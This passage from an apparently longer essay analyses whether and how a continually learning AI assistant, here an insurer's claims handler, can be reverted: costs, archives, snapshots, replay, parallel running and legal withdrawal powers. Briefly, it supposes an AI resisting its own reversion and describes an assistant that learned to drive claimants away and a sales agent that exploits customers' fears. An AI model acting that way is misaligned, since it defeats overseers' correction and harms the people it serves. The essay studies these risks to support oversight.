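| Exact earlier copy | None | Available if someone saved it |
| Old and new side by side | Only with different people | Possible on the same cases |
| Replay of experience | Slow, one person at a time | Often possible from records |
| Interests of those who hold the knowledge | Pay, careers and status | Mainly those of the people around it |
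| Consent to a change | Often from many parties | From one owner, or from everyone who shares it |

Restoring a saved copy of the assistant doesn't undo how people have adapted to it. Adjusters have changed how they work, and repair firms have learned which estimates get approved. Part of the resistance to reverting an AI system is therefore ordinary human inertia, which saved copies don't reduce.

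Running two versions side by side reduces the uncertainty that makes people cling to what they have. The December copy could keep handling real claims while the April copy worked through the same files without sending anything. A railway could not try out a wider gauge this way without building another line. But claimants would reply only to the December copy's letters, so the trial wouldn't show how they would have replied to letters from the April copy. For the same reason, replaying stored claims can teach a restored copy what happened when the other version handled them, but not always what would have happened if the restored copy had handled them itself.

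In a human institution, the people who know how the work is done may also gain from keeping it that way. They can withhold their help, threaten to resign or campaign against the change. The collieries had a right to be paid for their wagons and no reason to give it up. The insurer's assistant is not paid a salary, and an engineer can copy its notes without asking it. But managers whose bonuses depend on closing files quickly will defend the December version, and the team that trained it may too.

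The assistant may sometimes resist being reverted. OpenAI's long-horizon model looked for ways around restrictions to finish its tasks, and a system that treated its own reversion as an obstacle might do the same. That would give AI a source of inertia similar to the human one. The resistance would come from the system's aims, which it could acquire in its original training as well as on the job.

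The biggest difference between reverting a private assistant and a shared one is whose consent is needed. A single manager may be able to revert the insurer's own assistant, but if a supplier runs it on its own computers, the supplier must also agree and must have kept the old version. If twenty insurers share one store of memories and one of them wants to revert it, the nineteen without a problem will object. Farmers who use insects to control pests face a similar difficulty. In another study in Puffert's survey, the insects worked only if all the neighbouring farms stopped spraying, because drifting pesticide killed them. Where there were many farms, persuading them all to stop often cost too much.

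### Which kinds of inertia learning adds

On-the-job learning clearly creates the kind of investment that switching-cost theory centers on, which suits only one version and would have to be repeated after a switch. It also brings increasing returns, at least until learning levels off, because each month of experience makes the current version harder to beat. Staff and software also come to fit the system, though more slowly, as they adjust to what it knows. All three effects can build up within a year or two, whereas railway gauges and coal wagons took decades to become so entrenched.

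Much of the inertia in the coal-wagon case and in Pierson's account of politics comes from officials with careers to protect, legal rights to compensation and a long list of people who must agree. Learning alone does not give an AI system these sources of inertia. It acquires them only when people arrange its ownership, contracts or shared memory in ways that produce them. For an assistant that serves one firm, changing supplier is therefore a much better comparison. It predicts that the firm will be reluctant to revert the assistant, but that a large enough benefit or penalty will overcome this reluctance.

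The comparison with institutions becomes more accurate as more parties depend on the same learned state. If a payment system had learned from a thousand banks, an engineer could still load an exact earlier copy in minutes. But getting all the banks to accept the loss of what it had learned since then, on the same day, would be a political problem, even if the system were only six months old.

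## Can reverting be kept affordable?

Reverting a system takes its recent learning out of service but doesn't require erasing it. The insurer can store the December copy of its assistant, run the April copy, and then restore whatever learning proves sound. The €227,000 cost of reverting in December is based on the April copy having to relearn everything from new claims. If firms can restore most of the learning within weeks, they have much less reason to patch a faulty system instead of reverting it.

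### Archiving the faulty version

In *Governed Capability Evolution*, Qin, Luan and colleagues (2026) built a prototype of such an archive for a simulated robot arm. Each skill, such as grasping or placing an object, is a separate module with its own version history, so reverting the grasping module leaves the placing module unchanged. When a new version fails, the software restores the previous one. It can also demote the failed version, keeping it available for tests but not for real tasks.

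The insurer could treat the December notes similarly. Staff would add them to the April copy in batches and, after each batch, test for unequal treatment of districts. They might start with notes about repair firms, which are unlikely to bring back the habit, and add those about document requests last.

Suppose this takes a month, costs €50,000 in staff time and recovers 80% of the advantage that the December copy would still have by then. The insurer would lose about €35,000 through poorer work during the month and €38,000 afterwards, so reverting would cost €123,000 in total. The insurer counted €170,000 for the patch, so it would now choose to revert. It would still revert if it could recover at least 56% of the advantage.

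To decide which notes are worth the trouble, staff need to know what each one contributes. Qiu (2026), in *Context Scaling*, defines this as

ΔU_i = E[U | c] − E[U | c∖{i}],

where U is the value of the work, c is everything the model reads, i is one note and E means the average over many tasks. Staff can estimate it by running the same claims with and without the note. Overlapping notes complicate the result. If two notes warn about the same repair firm, removing either one changes nothing, although removing both could be expensive. One remedy is to add the notes in many different orders and average what each contributes. This takes many runs, so the insurer would probably do it for groups of notes.

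Notes that the assistant derived from other notes need more care. Ding and colleagues describe a repair method that withdraws everything derived from a bad source, then readmits only items that pass a check and whose own sources are sound. In the study they cite, this brought agents' exposure to invalid memories close to zero. But the method needs a complete record of each item's sources, and a summary that blends hundreds of claims destroys that record. Agents cannot yet reliably work out these connections themselves. On one benchmark in the survey, current memory systems scored only 3% on tasks where a change to one entry should have carried through to others.

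Some archives protect the history by preventing any changes to it, which conflicts with claimants' right to erasure. The insurer needs an archive it can edit and a separate record of each edit.

### What readable memory costs

Staff can choose which notes to readmit only if they can read them, and storing what the system learned outside the model's weights doesn't guarantee that they can. Some systems save the model's internal calculations, rather than text, so that it can pick up where it left off. *Memory-Centric Continual Learning for AI Agents* explains that people can hardly inspect or edit these saved states, and that only the model that produced them can use them.

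Storing what an agent learns as ordinary text also has disadvantages. Knowledge in the weights may help with cases unlike those it was learned from, and the agent does not have to look it up. An agent that finds a written note may still not follow it. Ding and colleagues cite a study in which agents violated a user's earlier correction most of the time, even though they had recalled it.

*Prosaic Continual Learning* acknowledges that training models to write short, useful notes as written memory might produce very dense notes that people struggle to understand. But it also notes that giving each client its own weights may lose the savings from processing many clients' requests together.

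The capability a firm gives up by choosing readable memory depends on the work, as the earlier comparison of eight learning methods showed. If readable memory made the insurer's learning 10% less valuable, the insurer would lose about €181,000 over the first two years. The archive saves €104,000 when the insurer reverts in December, so the insurer would need almost two such reversions in two years to make up that loss. Counting the claimants' losses would strengthen the case for readable memory, but a firm that ignores them and faces strong competition might reasonably choose the opaque system.

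Readable notes also help only if somebody reads them. An audit in the survey examined 2,050 entries in ChatGPT users' stored memories and found that the system had created 96% of them without the user's authorisation.

### Frequent snapshots

A firm that saves copies more often discards less sound learning when it reverts. The insurer saves a copy each month and knows only that the fault appeared during May. If the fault began in mid-May, daily copies would have let the insurer keep another two weeks of learning, worth about €25,000. Most of the €227,000 cost would remain, because it comes from the months when nobody noticed the fault.

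Daily copies of the system can help engineers find out when a fault began. They can test the copy from the middle of the year, then the one from the middle of whichever half must contain the fault's first appearance, and so on. With 365 copies, they need about nine tests. Once they know the date, they know which experiences to examine before replaying any. This search works only if the fault persisted once it appeared and the test can detect it while it is still weak.

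Storing a full set of weights every day could be expensive, so engineers may save only the parts that changed. Even then, *How might continual learning affect safety and alignment?* notes that keeping many snapshots of an agent could become prohibitively expensive if its memory is large. One system in the survey by Ding and colleagues instead logs every event, so it can easily rebuild its exact state at any past moment, but the log keeps growing.

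A snapshot is useful only while the insurer has a model and software that can read it. If the supplier has retired the model, or volunteers have stopped maintaining the memory software, the insurer may have an intact snapshot that it can't use. A contract could require the supplier to keep each model available for as long as the insurer keeps snapshots that depend on it.

### Replaying screened experience

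Replay lets the April copy relearn from stored claims much faster than from new ones, but the insurer has to keep it from relearning the fault. The insurer can remove suspect claims before the replay, or replay them all and reject updates that make the copy worse.

Rejecting bad updates is hard because a system that tries many updates and keeps those with the best scores will keep some that scored well by luck. Ding and colleagues describe a statistical gate that limits this risk. It works like a series of bets that an update is an improvement, and it accepts the update only when the winnings are so large that they are unlikely to be due to luck. The system can check the score any number of times without raising the risk of a false acceptance above the chosen limit.

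To take a similar precaution with live learning, *How might continual learning affect safety and alignment?* suggests withholding each change to the weights until a monitor has approved the output behind it, so that the agent learns nothing from rejected outputs. This works for outputs that look wrong individually. But each of the assistant's document requests looked reasonable, and the unfairness was visible only when the auditor compared districts. The insurer would therefore have to screen updates in groups large enough to make that comparison.

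### When the fault and the skill come from the same cases

Screening is hardest when the system learned something useful and something harmful from the same experience. The assistant learned from the insurer's past claims which documents help to settle a claim. It also learned from some of them that asking for more documents makes claimants give up. If staff remove those claims, the assistant loses some of its skill at choosing documents, but if they keep them, it may again learn to discourage claimants with extra requests.

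Removing most of the bad cases may not be enough. Ding and colleagues cite a study of agents that shared a memory of past attempts. A biased evaluator had judged some of those attempts, and its bias spread to later agents. The study found no safe level of contamination, even with an ideal method of condensing the memory. The insurer's fault is similar because the managers' measure counted an abandoned claim as a success.

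Staff may be able to correct the measure and keep the cases. If the records show why each file closed, staff can mark abandoned claims as failures and replay all the claims. The April copy would then learn to avoid unnecessary requests and still learn which documents are useful. This works only if the insurer has kept the original records as well as the assistant's conclusions. Another study in the survey found that a memory with an outdated conclusion and no source was worse than an empty one, because the agent was confident and could not correct itself. Saving the source before the conclusion solved the problem.

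Better records do not help when the skill itself is the problem. *How might continual learning affect safety and alignment?* observes that people whose jobs involve selling or negotiating often become better at manipulating others. An AI sales agent might likewise sell more because it has learned to exploit customers' fears. Its owner can archive the agent and examine every note, but still has to choose between the extra sales and treating customers honestly.

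Mixed experience could also make the insurer prefer the patch again. If the insurer could recover only 40% of the December copy's advantage, because the rest came from claims from which the copy also learned the fault, reverting would cost about €200,000 even with the archive, more than the €170,000 it counts for patching.

### Moving memories to another model

If the fault is in the weights, the insurer can give its notes to a different model. An anecdote in *Prosaic Continual Learning* suggests that this handover may be less simple than the essay predicts, because the same notes can produce different behaviour in different models. Claude ignored a stored note that was irrelevant to the conversation, while Kimi K2.5, a model from another company, kept bringing it up.

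Qiu predicts that as models improve, special methods for selecting and presenting information will matter less, while access to facts about the current situation will still matter. For the insurer, a stored list of repair firms that overcharge would remain useful, but stored instructions on how to summarise an estimate might not. Qiu's paper contains no experiments, so this is a hypothesis for the insurer to test.

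*Memory-Centric Continual Learning for AI Agents* offers four checks for finding where a transfer fails: whether the memory still exists, whether the agent can find it, whether the agent uses it and whether the results improve. The insurer could give the new model the same claims with and without the notes, then apply these checks wherever the notes made no difference. The insurer should also test for the old fault, which a successful transfer could carry over to the new model.

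Ding and colleagues describe tools for moving memories between different companies' models, along with a record of where each memory came from. The tools depend on the sending model's memories being trustworthy, which may be a poor assumption for an insurer that is changing models because of a learned fault.

### Running the old version on part of the work

A firm can also keep the old version running after it adopts a new one. In tests by Qin and colleagues, both versions of a skill received the same information, but only the current one controlled the robot arm. Running the versions in parallel revealed 40% of the faults found before release, and separate tests revealed the other 60%. Only parallel running showed, for example, that some versions retried too often.

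The prototype combined parallel running with other checks before and after release. Over six rounds of updates, it kept every unsafe version out of use. Adopting every update without checks raised the rate of unsafe releases to 60% by the last round. The arm completed 67.4% of its tasks with the checks, 72.9% without them and 65.5% with no updates. On these averages, the checks preserved only about a quarter of the gain from updating, although the difference between 67.4% and 72.9% could be due to chance. The researchers planted the faults and produced the new versions by simulated refinement, so the test provides little evidence about faults that a system learns at work.

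Parallel running would not show the insurer how claimants respond to the old version's letters, but giving the April copy a random 5% of real claims would. If the copy stopped learning at the end of April, this trial would cost about €9,200 in poorer work by the end of December. The insurer could compare how often each version asked for documents and how often claimants gave up. If this comparison had exposed the habit by the end of June, reverting then would have cost €140,000 less than in December. The trial would therefore pay for itself if it made discovery by the end of June about seven percentage points more likely, even before counting the harm it would prevent.

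The old copy must have its own memory, or it may pick up the fault from the new one. It also needs the same software updates. This takes some work, but it keeps the old copy functioning for when the insurer needs it, and keeps some adjusters used to working with it.

### Rehearsing a reversion

Saving an old version doesn't guarantee that a system can return to it. Qin and colleagues put new versions into use, then disturbed the arm's sensors, movements or surroundings until the software tried to revert to the old version. It restored a safe, working state in 79.6% of attempts. Part of this success came from checking before each release that the old version would still load and that the software could still detect a failure. The researchers calculated from their logs that the success rate would have been 58.3% without that check.

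Few researchers who work on agents with lasting memory have studied recovery. Ding and colleagues surveyed 435 works and labelled each with every stage of a memory's life that it covered. They found some form of rollback in 27 works, compared with 269 that deal with retrieving memories and 200 with writing them. After collecting an initial set of works, they ran 15 more rounds of searching, many of them specifically for rollback, deletion and related subjects. None of the works from before 2025 included rollback, while 9.5% of those from 2026 did.

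The figure of 27 is approximate. A second person independently labelled 236 of the works, and of the 19 that at least one labeller marked as covering rollback, the two agreed on only 11. The count also includes works on undoing unfinished tasks or outside effects, so fewer than 27 may deal with the kind of reversion the insurer needs. Labelling errors could not plausibly explain the large gap between the number of works on rollback and the number on retrieval. But the survey covers research publications, and commercial products may differ.

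Database engineers set targets for how much recent work they are willing to lose and how long they are willing to be out of service. An AI system's owner could do the same. The insurer might decide to lose no more than a month of learning and to be running again within a day. It could then restore an old copy on a test system every few months and measure whether it meets both targets. It would need this check even if the system performed well every day, because results from a memory test in the survey showed that completing tasks and having a recoverable memory are separate abilities.

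A rehearsal should include unfinished work. A restored agent may repeat a payment request in slightly different words, so the payment system treats it as a new one. Ding and colleagues describe a safeguard that records every irreversible action and gives the restored agent the recorded result instead of letting it act again. The insurer could test this safeguard with a dummy payment. Adjusters could also practise checking repair estimates themselves for a day, so that they still know how when the old copy returns.

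### Releasing tested snapshots

A developer can avoid many of these problems by letting the system learn internally and releasing only tested snapshots. *How might continual learning affect safety and alignment?* considers it plausible that companies will do this with their most open-ended learning agents. Each snapshot would directly replace the previous one, with new releases as often as the developer could test them thoroughly. Clients would always have a tested version to return to and would not build their work around learning that nobody had evaluated.

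The post's forecast is tentative. It assumes that openly available agents do not push companies to release continuously learning systems, and that regulators do not object to a large gap between what companies use internally and what they sell. Cursor already tests each new version of Composer before release, but its cycle of only about five hours limits how much testing it can do.

Waiting for tests also costs money. Suppose the insurer's supplier takes a snapshot every month and spends two weeks testing it. The insurer would use each lesson about a month late on average, which in the running example would cost about €100,000 over the assistant's life. That is less than half the cost of reverting in December, but the insurer would pay it even if no fault ever appeared.

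The insurer's most useful lessons concern its own repair firms and policies, so a snapshot the supplier makes for all its clients would not contain them. Either the supplier would have to test a separate version for each client, or the client would have to store its lessons in notes that keep changing between releases. Months of notes are also hard to imitate in a test because, according to the post, entries in a real memory build on one another over time in ways that artificial examples may not reproduce.

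### Legal powers to withdraw a system

All of these measures leave the decision with a firm that will bear part of the loss, but a legal order can take that decision away from it. Under Article 20 of the European Union's AI Act, a provider that has reason to think its high-risk AI system breaks the Act's rules must immediately correct, withdraw, disable or recall it, as appropriate. A patch can count as a correction, so the article does not require reversion. Under Article 79, national authorities can order correction, withdrawal or recall, and the deadline is normally 15 working days at most. A firm that had rehearsed reverting could meet that deadline more easily than one that had to design and test a patch.

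The Act also has rules for high-risk systems that keep learning after release. Article 15 requires developers to reduce the risk that biased outputs influence what the system learns later. The insurer's assistant acquired its habit through this kind of feedback. Article 43 requires a new assessment after a substantial modification, but changes that the provider planned and documented at the first assessment do not count as substantial. A large, unplanned patch might need a new assessment, which may give the provider a reason to restore a version that has already passed.

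These duties do not yet apply. The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (July 2026) reports that amendments have postponed the high-risk rules to 2 December 2027 for the sensitive uses that the Act lists, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products that other EU safety laws cover. The Act's list includes risk assessment and pricing for life and health insurance but not handling household claims, so the insurer's assistant would probably fall outside it.

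An authority can order a withdrawal only if it learns about the fault. *Comprehensive AI governance requires addressing non-model capability gains* (Goemans, Altman and colleagues, 2026) suggests continued monitoring of models that learn after release. Wilf-Townsend says that monitoring every client's version could threaten privacy. He also asks whether these versions will run on the developer's computers or the clients'. If they run on the developer's, an authority could have that one company withdraw them all. Otherwise, it might have to reach every client.

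In the United States, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) has gone further and required companies to delete models. In a 2021 settlement, the photo-app maker Everalbum had to delete facial-recognition models built from users' photos. In 2023, the FTC alleged that facial recognition at the pharmacy chain Rite Aid had wrongly identified customers as shoplifters, more often in Black and Asian neighbourhoods. The settlement barred Rite Aid from using such technology for surveillance for five years and required it to delete the images it had collected and any algorithms built from them.

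A deletion order like this covers archived copies as well as the one in use, so the firm cannot inspect the old system and reuse its sound parts. That is appropriate when the firm had no right to the data. When the data are lawful but the system learned the wrong things from them, an authority could order the firm to stop using the faulty version but let it keep a sealed copy. The firm would then lose less by complying, and investigators would still have the evidence.
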